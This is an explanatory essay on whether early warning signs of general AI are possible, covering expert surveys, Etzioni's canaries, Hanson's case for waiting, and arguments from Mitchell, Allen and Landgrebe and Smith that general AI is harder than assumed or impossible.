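# Early warning of general AI: what benchmarks and transparency can show, and whether general AI is harder than assumed

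## What would count as early warning of general AI?

Early warning of general AI means evidence that it is near, available soon enough for people to prepare. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. A chess program that beats every human player is not general, because it can do nothing else. A general system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and learn a job it had not been trained to do. Several companies are trying to build such a system, and researchers have disagreed for decades about how close anyone is.

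People disagree about whether general AI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there". Neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. The term "AGI" was once confined to technical papers, but its meaning has since shifted, as Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

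### Definitions, and the signs that go with them

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level across a wide range of domains. (Language models wrote most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised.) The definition is close to the one in OpenAI's founding charter, and it leaves open which tasks qualify and how much work amounts to "most". Anyone who adopts it would look for signs in paid work, such as how many of an accountant's or a programmer's weekly tasks an AI system can do as well as they can.

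The best-known surveys of AI researchers use a more demanding standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and used the same definition as the first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which is that HLMI is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes manual work, and the respondents expected it to be 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home. The machine must also be cheaper, so a system that equals a good engineer at ten times her salary does not qualify. An AI system that excelled at office work but could not do manual work might meet RAND's definition, depending on how one counts "most", but would fail the survey's. Progress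 in robotics is therefore a central sign of HLMI but a marginal one under a definition based on cognitive work.

HLMI also has looser meanings. In their survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016), Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone set the threshold at an average adult's performance on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. Sarma and colleagues use the term in both the strict and the loose sense. A forecast date for HLMI therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used.

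Small changes of wording can shift expert forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation of labour only by 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly. Sarma and colleagues explain that the labour question requires economic deployment as well as capability. However, both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which some respondents may have ignored. Grace and colleagues list other possible causes, but do not know which of them matters. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the labour question made people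 think first about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

The gap remained in a later round of the survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on answers that researchers gave in December 2024, puts the two dates at 2042 and 2098. That round had 1,580 respondents and probably under-represents the leading AI companies, whose staff now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its sample. The question's format also affects the answers. In the 2023 round, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The dates have moved earlier from round to round, which is some evidence of how researchers' expectations are changing, but they are too unreliable to time a warning.

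Other definitions include a way to measure progress. Sarma and colleagues describe one by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who divide general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and score AI systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. "Transformative AI" refers to AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which forecasters often take to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. That would have to be measured through national accounts, since exam scores could not show whether it had happened.

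It also matters what the warning is meant to precede. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A fall in clerical employment might give useful warning of a wider social upheaval, but it would come too late to warn of a dangerous system inside a laboratory.

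A shared definition would not end the argument. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, defining AGI for them as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% answered that it already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is too small to show what the field as a whole believes, but it fits Sarma and colleagues' observation that people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

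### The vocabulary of warning

Tsunami warnings illustrate the basic terms. When an earthquake shifts the sea floor and sends a wave toward a coastal town, seismometers record the shaking and pressure sensors on the seabed record the passing wave. Each reading is an indicator, something observable that people track because it should change their estimate of how near an event is. The lead time is the time between the siren and the wave's arrival. The response time is how long the town needs to get everyone uphill once people have accepted the warning. A warning is fully useful only if the lead time is longer than the response time. Ten minutes may be enough for a healthy family but is too short for a hospital that needs an hour to move its patients.

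The town has a false alarm if the siren sounds and no wave comes, and a miss if a wave comes and the siren stays silent. With the same instruments, the town can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it sounds the siren at weaker readings, it will miss fewer waves but send people up the hill unnecessarily more often, and after a few false alarms some of them will ignore the siren.

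The most familiar tool for measuring AI progress is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. Other indicators include spending on computing and the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. Cremer and Whittlestone use the word "canary" only for an indicator that, once reached, suggests that much larger advances will soon follow. Transparency means that developers disclose, to the public or to inspectors, what their systems can do and how they use those systems internally.

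The comparison with tsunamis has limits. Oceanographers have records of many past waves and can count how often their instruments failed. There is no agreed case of general AI arriving, so we can't work out how often a given benchmark would miss it. Everyone in the town would also agree that a wave had come, whereas people disagreed about Huang's announcement.

### Three separate questions

People debating early warning often treat three questions as one: whether signs exist before general AI arrives, whether outsiders can see them, and whether anyone acts on them.

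Whether there are early signs of general AI depends on how AI develops, not on how open developers are. Cremer and Whittlestone expect signs because, in engineering and in the development of a mind, capabilities tend to arrive in sequence, and some make many others possible. But if one last missing ingredient turned a mediocre system into a general one, even an inspector inside the laboratory would see little beforehand.

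Whether the public sees an early warning depends on who holds the evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids, and attributed it to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society cautioned that the proof still needed independent scrutiny, so it is uncertain how much the model had achieved. The public learned of the proposed solution only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

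Even a sign that everyone can see may change nothing. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Presumably he doubts that the evidence alone will persuade them.

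Each failure needs a different remedy. Better measurement helps if signs exist but current tests miss them. Disclosure rules help if only companies can see the signs, but they don't help a government that has no plan for responding.

### Two positions

Some researchers think society should choose warning signs of general AI now and watch for them. Cremer and Whittlestone took this idea from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had urged researchers to identify such signs, or "canaries", for advanced AI. They argue that forecasts of dates cannot guide policy well, because experts disagree by decades and a date doesn't tell policymakers how AI will develop in the meantime. Policy also moves slowly, and sudden progress would be especially hard to manage once its effects had begun. On this view, people don't need to know when general AI will come, as long as they know which developments should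 change their minds and have preparations ready when those developments occur.

Others reply that general intelligence may be far more complicated than the forecasts assume. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces past overconfidence to a few recurring fallacies. If she is right, an impressive result may reflect a skill that contributes little to general intelligence, and general AI may be much further off than it looks. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Some who expect AGI soon also see large gaps. Hassabis now forecasts it for 2028 or 2029, yet in April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still to solve, according to Tom's Guide. The usual signs could mislead even if general AI is close, so that claim is separate from the claim that it is far off.

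How likely general AI is after a warning sign depends partly on how likely it seemed before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an indicator fires 80% of the time when general AI is less than five years away and 20% of the time when it is not. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of four, and multiplying the earlier odds by that ratio gives the updated odds. A person who began at even odds moves to four to one, or 80%. A person who thinks general AI is very hard, and who began at 5% (odds of 1 to 19), moves to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If the second person's starting estimate is right, roughly five in six alarms from this same indicator will be false.

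The indicator can also become less reliable if general AI is harder than assumed. If general intelligence takes ten separate abilities rather than three, AI systems will pass the early milestones with most of the work still ahead, and false alarms will be more common. If the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 40%, the likelihood ratio falls to two, and the sceptic who started at 5% ends below 10%.

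But if general AI is harder to build than assumed, there is also more time for researchers to develop better benchmarks, for legislators to write disclosure rules, and for false alarms to show which indicators to drop. If general AI is near, more of the alarms will be correct, but people will have to rely on today's crude measures. So someone who thinks general AI is far off has good reason to distrust the current signs and still fund better ones.

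Even if general AI takes a long time to arrive, the warning may be short, because progress could be slow for years and then speed up if AI systems take over AI research. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Evidence for such a speed-up is mixed so far, and testing whether a new algorithm helps still takes a long time. But if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next one easier, decades of progress could happen in years, and a warning that seemed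 early would leave far less time than expected.

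## Why watch for signs of general AI?

Since a warning might leave so little time, the obvious alternative is to prepare now. Anyone who favours watching for signs has to show that it is better than both preparing now and doing nothing. The case for watching rests on four premises: people know too little about general AI today to steer it well, signs will appear before it arrives, preparation will work better once they have appeared, and the signs will leave enough time to prepare. The last premise is the weakest, and most of the dispute is about it.

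### Steering a technology before anyone knows its effects

Steering a technology early is difficult because of Collingridge's dilemma, which the British historian of science David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know which changes to make, because most of the harm appears only after the technology is widely used. By then, companies and customers depend on it and resist changing it. A legislature could easily have set exhaust rules for cars in 1905, but the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not trace Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust until the 1950s, when millions of people were driving.

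The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), reviewed four decades of experience and concluded that the dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds. Regulators did well where the technology was new but the pollutant was familiar. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where nobody could calculate the risks reliably but a fairly small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments in recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. The experiments then resumed under tighter laboratory rules.

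Parson counts AI among the hard cases for regulation. The term covers many different activities, so a rule may restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones, and developers can often avoid it by making a small change. Regulators can safely act late, as they did with cars, only if the damage builds gradually and is reversible.

Monitoring aims to reveal the effects of general AI sooner, while the technology is still easy to control. Collingridge's own remedy was to keep technologies controllable, so that people could still correct mistakes late on. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), warn that applying his criteria strictly might stop new technologies altogether. They also note that he was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". Parson would have regulators adopt some controls before the risks are clear, then tighten or loosen them with experience.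 Regulators can only make those adjustments well if somebody is measuring how the technology is developing.

### Etzioni's four canaries

Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to want early signs of general AI but no reason to expect them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in 2020, expected them. He had argued for years with people such as Nick Bostrom, who feared that machines far more intelligent than humans could destroy humanity. He had also polled AI researchers and presented the results as a refutation of Bostrom. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a critical reply in MIT Technology Review, argued that Bostrom's book was influential because it explained the danger, not because of its surveys.

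The canaries were Etzioni's attempt to move the argument from opinion to evidence. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he said he had tired of an exchange in which one side calls general AI distant and the other says it could come in five years. If the canaries fell, AI was much closer than people had thought. If they didn't, it was still hypothetical, "decades, maybe even centuries out". His article *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (2020) proposed four:

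- An AI system that formulates its own learning problems. It would choose what to learn, label the data and define success, work that human engineers did for the systems of the time.
- Self-driving cars that drive as well as people, even in unusual situations such as a wheelchair user crossing the street.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, as well as read scans.
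- Limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Etzioni told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer. A substantive dialogue on a rich topic would be the sign, and chatbots now manage that routinely.

He left out victories at games such as Go because he credited them to the engineers who had framed the problem. He also left out the full Turing test because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level, so the warning would come too late.

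Etzioni wrote that if a warning sign of general AI appeared, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Until then, he thought, fear of superintelligence distracted people from existing problems, such as discrimination in credit scoring and AI's effect on jobs. He told Stanford HAI that he was not recommending complacency and that research on cooperation between people and machines should continue in the meantime.

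### Hanson's case for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson gave reasons not to prepare for general AI now if there will be ample time later. He argued that people will know more later about how AI systems work and how firms use them, and that resources they save now will still be available. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he added that money invested today would pay for far more analysis in future. He compares early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Engineers look for faults in a nuclear plant by taking a particular design and asking what happens if a certain pipe bursts or strut breaks. Hanson doubts that anyone can do much of this for a machine whose design nobody knows.

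Hanson would make an exception if AI progress were very "lumpy", coming in a few large jumps. Suppose general AI is two hundred years away on average. If it could arrive in a single jump at any time, the chance is about one in two hundred every year, including next year, and Hanson agrees that this would be high enough to justify acting. But if general AI needs many small advances, it will probably arrive fairly close to the average date, and next year is almost certainly safe. Hanson thinks innovation mostly comes in small steps, in computing as elsewhere. He also put human-level AI at least a century away.

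Hanson made both statements before ChatGPT was released. Even for someone who accepts his dates, his argument from ignorance weakens as researchers gain real systems to study. If today's systems resemble the eventual general one, researchers can already do some of the concrete work he wanted to postpone. If they don't, his comparison with the year 1000 still applies.

Hanson wants some people, perhaps a dozen or a hundred, to keep asking whether the time for serious work has come. He told AI Impacts that "maybe it's time to set up a tracking system" so that people would find out when it had.

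### If general AI is generations away

If nobody now alive will see general AI, safety techniques designed today may not suit machines built in 2150, and Hanson's argument for saving the money is at its strongest. But later generations can't go back and collect data that nobody recorded. The most useful thing to leave them may be a set of measurement tools, with results recorded over many years, that helps them recognise general AI as it approaches.

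Hanson had been studying one such record, O*NET, a database of American occupations. At various times over twenty years, people had rated about 800 kinds of job from one to five on how automated they were. He found that about 25 mostly mundane features of a job predicted half the variation in automation, and that the pattern had hardly changed. An analyst can learn little about the pace of change from a single round of ratings, but could see a departure from the trend with decades of them. However, O*NET does not separate AI from other kinds of automation.

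Records of AI systems would have a similar use. A researcher in 2100 who wants to know whether progress has sped up will need old tests and scores, and ideally working copies of old systems to run on new tests. Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed that governments measure AI progress themselves.

People in the year 1000, Hanson's example, could not have known what we would want to measure, but some of their records proved useful anyway. Diarists in Kyoto needed no theory of climate to note when the cherry trees flowered, and climate scientists now use those dates to estimate spring temperatures a thousand years ago. A record of AI progress could still be useless, however, if its keepers measured the wrong skills.

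### Would the signs leave enough time?

One critic answered Etzioni almost paragraph by paragraph on the forum LessWrong, in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*. The critic largely accepted the canaries and agreed that an AI doctor would mean human-level AI was not far away, but asked how that would leave ample time to prepare. Etzioni didn't estimate how long the gap would be or how long preparation would take. The critic also thought it naive to think of preparation as off-switches and red lines.

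Any milestone chosen as a warning of general AI involves a tradeoff between how early it comes and how convincing it is. A system that could do everything a doctor does would already have many of the abilities that general AI requires, so it would be a convincing sign but probably a late one. An easier milestone would leave more time, but it would be weaker evidence, and fewer people would act on it. Outsiders might also notice some signs only after a delay. For example, regulators could keep a capable AI doctor out of hospitals for years, and the public would not see that the milestone had been reached.

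The critic also applied Etzioni's reasoning to disease. A local outbreak comes before a pandemic, so by that reasoning a government could wait to fund the CDC, the American public health agency, until it saw an outbreak spreading. The outbreak would be a real warning, but an infection can cross the world in weeks and a good health agency takes years to build. The parody works against the claim of "ample time" but works less well against Hanson. Governments have fought many epidemics and know roughly what a health agency needs, whereas Hanson doubts that anyone knows what to build for general AI.

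Etzioni compared early preparation to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should act as if God exists, however improbable that is, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. He was right that such arguments can justify almost anything. But the critic thought the chance of human-level AI arriving soon, though perhaps small, was much higher than the chance of a house fire, which people insure against. On that view, preparation can be justified by weighing the effort against the risk, without assuming infinite stakes.

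*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar case against Hanson. It argues that if general AI takes N years and learning to make it safe takes N + 5, the world is in trouble even if progress is gradual. It describes a scenario with a decade or two of worsening accidents, in which every proposed fix either fails or makes the systems less useful, so people keep experimenting with more powerful ones. Everyone sees the warnings, but nobody finds a solution in time. Hanson expects people to learn from AI failures as they happen, as they did from car crashes. He acknowledges that this works for cars because each crash is small and local, and that the question is how much AI failures would differ.

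Some choices also have to be made very early. The same writer argues that today's research shapes which kind of general AI people will build, and that some kinds will be harder to control. Researchers can abandon a dangerous approach fairly easily while it is decades from success, but hardly at all once working code is public. A comment under the LessWrong reply to Etzioni makes the same point. A warning sign that appeared ten years before general AI might therefore leave time to pass a law but come too late to change the direction of research.

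### Waiting and preparing compared

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance of general AI in some period, that its arrival would cause a loss of 100 if society were unprepared, and that preparation costs 3 and always works. Let w be the chance that, if general AI is coming, a warning arrives early enough for people to prepare.

Preparing now costs 3 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if general AI doesn't come. If it does, society loses 100 when the warning fails and pays 3 when it succeeds. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

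0.1 × (1 − w) × 100 + 0.1 × w × 3 = 10 − 9.7w.

This is below 3 only if w is above 7/9.7, or about 0.72. So someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of a timely warning should prepare now. The answer changes if general AI is much less likely, as the last column shows.

| Chance of a timely warning (w) | Cost of preparing now | Cost of waiting, 10% chance of general AI | Cost of waiting, 1% chance of general AI |
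|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.15 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

At 1%, waiting has a lower expected cost than preparing now, even with no warning, so a sceptic can reject early preparation without sharing Etzioni's confidence in canaries. The sceptic still gains from better monitoring: if it raises w from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected cost of waiting falls by about 0.3. For the person at 10%, the same improvement makes waiting better than preparing now and lowers the expected cost of the best option from 3 to 2.24. In either case, better monitoring is worthwhile if it costs less than it saves.

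The example leaves out false alarms. If there is a 20% chance of a false alarm when general AI is not coming, and society pays to prepare each time, the cost of waiting rises by 0.54 and w has to exceed about 0.78. Repeated alarms would cost more money and, Hanson fears, reduce public trust.

The assumption that preparation always works matters even more. If early preparation succeeds only half the time, because nobody yet knows what to prepare for, its expected cost rises to 8, and waiting is better once w exceeds about 0.21. That is close to Hanson's view. If early preparation always works but a rushed effort after the warning fails half the time, waiting costs at least 5.3 even when the warning is certain, and preparing now is always better. In practice, a government could also prepare in stages, starting now on the parts that take longest, such as training inspectors, and leaving until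 later the parts that depend on how the machines are built.

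## Why might general AI be far more complicated than assumed?

The chance of general AI in a given period could be near 1%, near 10%, or well above either, depending largely on how hard it is to build. People who say it is harder than forecasters assume mean different things. Some mean it will take longer, perhaps by generations. Others mean present methods will never produce it, however much companies spend, so someone will have to invent new ones. A few think nobody can ever build it.

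These claims have different consequences for early warning. If general AI is impossible, every alarm is false and money spent on watching for it is wasted. If it needs a new method, better scores from present systems are weak evidence that it is near, and people should watch for the new method, which could appear next year or in 2150. If it is only harder than assumed, the usual signs are still evidence, but more of them will appear before general AI arrives.

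### Mitchell's four fallacies

In 2015 carmakers and newspapers were promising self-driving cars by 2020, and they were wrong. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues that AI researchers so often make this kind of mistake because of four fallacies about intelligence.

The first is that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so any advance in a narrow skill brings general AI closer. For example, some people described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it assume that the last step will succeed because the first one did. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

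Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered Mitchell point by point in the discussion under Eevee's forum post *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He thought it misguided to say that GPT-3 was no step toward general AI, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining, which a chess program can't do. But he agreed that people underestimate the gap between games, where a machine can practise almost without limit, and tasks for which there is little data.

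Dreyfus's argument shows that early success doesn't guarantee later success, but early success can still be evidence. If one system improves at translation, programming and law exams together, that is better evidence of a route to general AI than a victory at a single game.

Dreyfus's case was weaker when he named particular feats. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could hardly be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against human players, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. Papert was right that a robot arm could play ping-pong, but reaching amateur level took more than half a century.

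The second fallacy Mitchell describes is that tasks are about as hard for machines as they are for people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about, which is now called Moravec's paradox. People walk through a crowded room without noticing the work involved, and that skill had far longer to evolve than the ability to do algebra. So a feat that impresses people, such as passing a bar exam, may be weak evidence of how much work remains.

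Ngo accepted the paradox but said it "also cuts the other way", since if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Bill Benzon replied in the same discussion that chess and Go are finite games on a small board, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended. Events so far have favoured Ngo. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI has since claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But Moravec would have expected this too, since machines reached that standard in mathematics before they could reliably tidy a kitchen.

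The third fallacy concerns what the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized in 1976 as "wishful mnemonics", labels that describe the ability a program's designers hope it has. One of Mitchell's examples is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading benchmark. When programs outscored people on it, news reports announced that computers read better than humans. Tom McCoy and two fellow linguists showed in 2019 how a program can do well on such tests without understanding the text. The language models they studied tended to classify a sentence as implying any other sentence built from the same words. For example, they would classify "The doctor was paid by the actor" as implying "The doctor paid the actor".

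Ngo called this point "true and important" and added planning as an example. Many programs "plan" by searching through a tree of possible moves, whereas a person planning a trip decides to fly before thinking about which door to leave by. But a flattering name doesn't prove that the ability is missing, and a dismissive one such as "autocomplete" can also mislead, so the only way to find out what a system can do is to test it.

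The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, which would mean that engineers need only a computer as powerful as a brain and the right software. Mitchell quotes a philosopher's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second would probably be enough, and Geoffrey Hinton's remark that networks had billions of connections while the brain has trillions, a gap he was "sure the hardware people will fix". She argues that human thought depends on the body. Neuroscientists find that the circuits for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving, and everyday language describes abstract things in physical terms, such as prices rising or an argument collapsing. She also doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from emotion, selfhood and common sense.

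Ngo disagreed with this point more than any other, because he found "embodied cognition" too vague to test. If it means that concepts combine several senses, some AI systems already learn from both images and text. If it means that thought needs perception and action, programs that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds have both. Eevee, who started the discussion, concluded only that building a mind without a body is probably harder for people, not that it is impossible. The neuroscience evidence is about how humans think and doesn't rule out other designs. Hardware has largely reached the brain's supposed speed. A single data-centre chip now performs about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision calculations per second, and some networks have a trillion connections. But nobody claims that one such chip is as intelligent as a person, so Mitchell was right that matching the brain's speed would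 not be enough.

The fallacies Mitchell describes explain why forecasts can be too confident, but they don't show when general AI will arrive. Another commenter on Eevee's post wished that sceptics such as Mitchell and Gary Marcus would build models and make numerical predictions, because he couldn't tell whether they expected general AI later than other experts did. Carl Shulman replied that Mitchell had sometimes spoken of a century or more, and added in 2023 that she seemed to be backing away from that.

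### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason why progress might slow as it continues. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045, a point he calls the Singularity. Kurzweil reasoned that computing improves exponentially, and that even the rate of growth is rising. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves's central objection, which they called the complexity brake, that "the human brain is getting harder to understand as we learn more".

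According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, general AI needs software as well as fast hardware. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves thought that none of these three routes would succeed by 2045. Understanding the brain in detail would require brain science to speed up enormously, which rarely happens in science. Extracts in *Existential risk from AI* contrast Kurzweil's smooth curves with the "unpredictable flashes of insight" that interrupt slow laboratory work. Duplicating a brain from a scan would still require knowing how its parts behave, much as a diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how it flies. The third route looked unlikely to succeed in time because AI research, too, was neither close to its goal nor improving exponentially.

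Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. He mainly argued that the brain repeats a limited number of structures many times, so scientists don't have to decipher every circuit separately. He added that the genome is too small to specify each circuit, and that much of an adult brain's complexity comes from what it has learned, which a machine could also learn.

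AI Impacts judged Allen's argument too poorly supported to settle the matter. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, one can't tell whether general AI will arrive by a given date without measuring the speed and the distance. Later events weakened Allen and Greaves's view that a detailed theory of the brain was necessary. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the boom that followed owed little to any new understanding of the brain. Neuroscientists still lack such a theory, yet AI has advanced quickly by the third route.

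Funding may still limit progress in AI. Each generation of language models has needed far more computing than the one before, and progress has continued because companies kept paying for it. If spending stopped growing, progress could slow even without a scientific barrier.

### The claim that general AI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* they argue that general AI is mathematically impossible, as a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible. They apply this even to a machine with the general cognitive ability of a crow. In outline:

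1. General AI needs technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, so general AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than complicated. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) lists the seven features they have in mind. A complex system gains and loses parts, its parts interact in many different ways, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. All four fundamental forces of physics are at work in it, and a steady supply of energy keeps it from reaching equilibrium. Averages over its possible states don't predict its path. It is also chaotic, meaning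 tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

Chaos is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose an error of size *e* in measuring today's weather doubles every *d* days, so that after *t* days it is *e* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, it lasts *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*) days. Halving the initial error therefore adds only *d* days. If *d* is two, forecasters who want ten more days must measure today's weather 32 times more accurately. Landgrebe and Smith argue that an approximate model of a brain fails for the same reason, because its results drift exponentially away from reality.

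Saba (2022), reviewing *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called its argument perhaps the strongest ever made against general AI. Landgrebe and Smith kept their conclusion in the book's revised second edition. Critics mostly attack the second and fourth steps of the argument.

On the fourth point, Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes what has been proved impossible from what can't be done with known mathematics. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no future discovery will change that. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as their model of impossibility, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. They show only that known mathematics can't model complex systems well enough. They answer that a remedy would take a discovery greater than the invention of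 calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought no such advance possible. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority. He also notes that such systems are algorithmic according to a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite.

Simon focuses on whether general AI needs such an exact model. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves like a hurricane. Similarly, even if the argument rules out a perfect copy of one person's mind, engineers may still be able to build another mind of similar ability.

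Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a machine must cope with a complex world as people do, and would need an accurate model of that world. Simon questions how well people cope, since nobody reliably predicts the stock market and the best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If rough models are good enough for people, they may be for machines too. Rapaport adds that a mind that tried to represent everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

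Progress in chatbots has also weakened Landgrebe and Smith's argument about language. They devoted a chapter to why machines would not master it, and thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. ChatGPT appeared within months. Chatbots still make mistakes, and talking well doesn't amount to general intelligence. But current chatbots routinely explain puns, which Landgrebe and Smith gave as an example of what conversation machines misunderstand. Engineers have largely overcome the limits their argument implied for language, so it deserves less trust about the limits that remain.

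### Why a complicated mind may not need a complicated design

Most of these replies rest on the idea that an engineer need not copy the brain. Aircraft designers, for example, copied birds' wings but not their flapping. Rapaport separates simulation, which produces the same results by any method, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal steps. A calculator can multiply 37 by 48 correctly without following the steps a schoolchild would use. He thinks AI needs only simulation, and that since human abilities vary widely, a machine need only fall somewhere within the human range.

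The other general reply is that simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour. Simon's example is the Game of Life, a grid in which each square is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes alive if exactly three are. These rules can produce moving shapes, repeating patterns and working computers.

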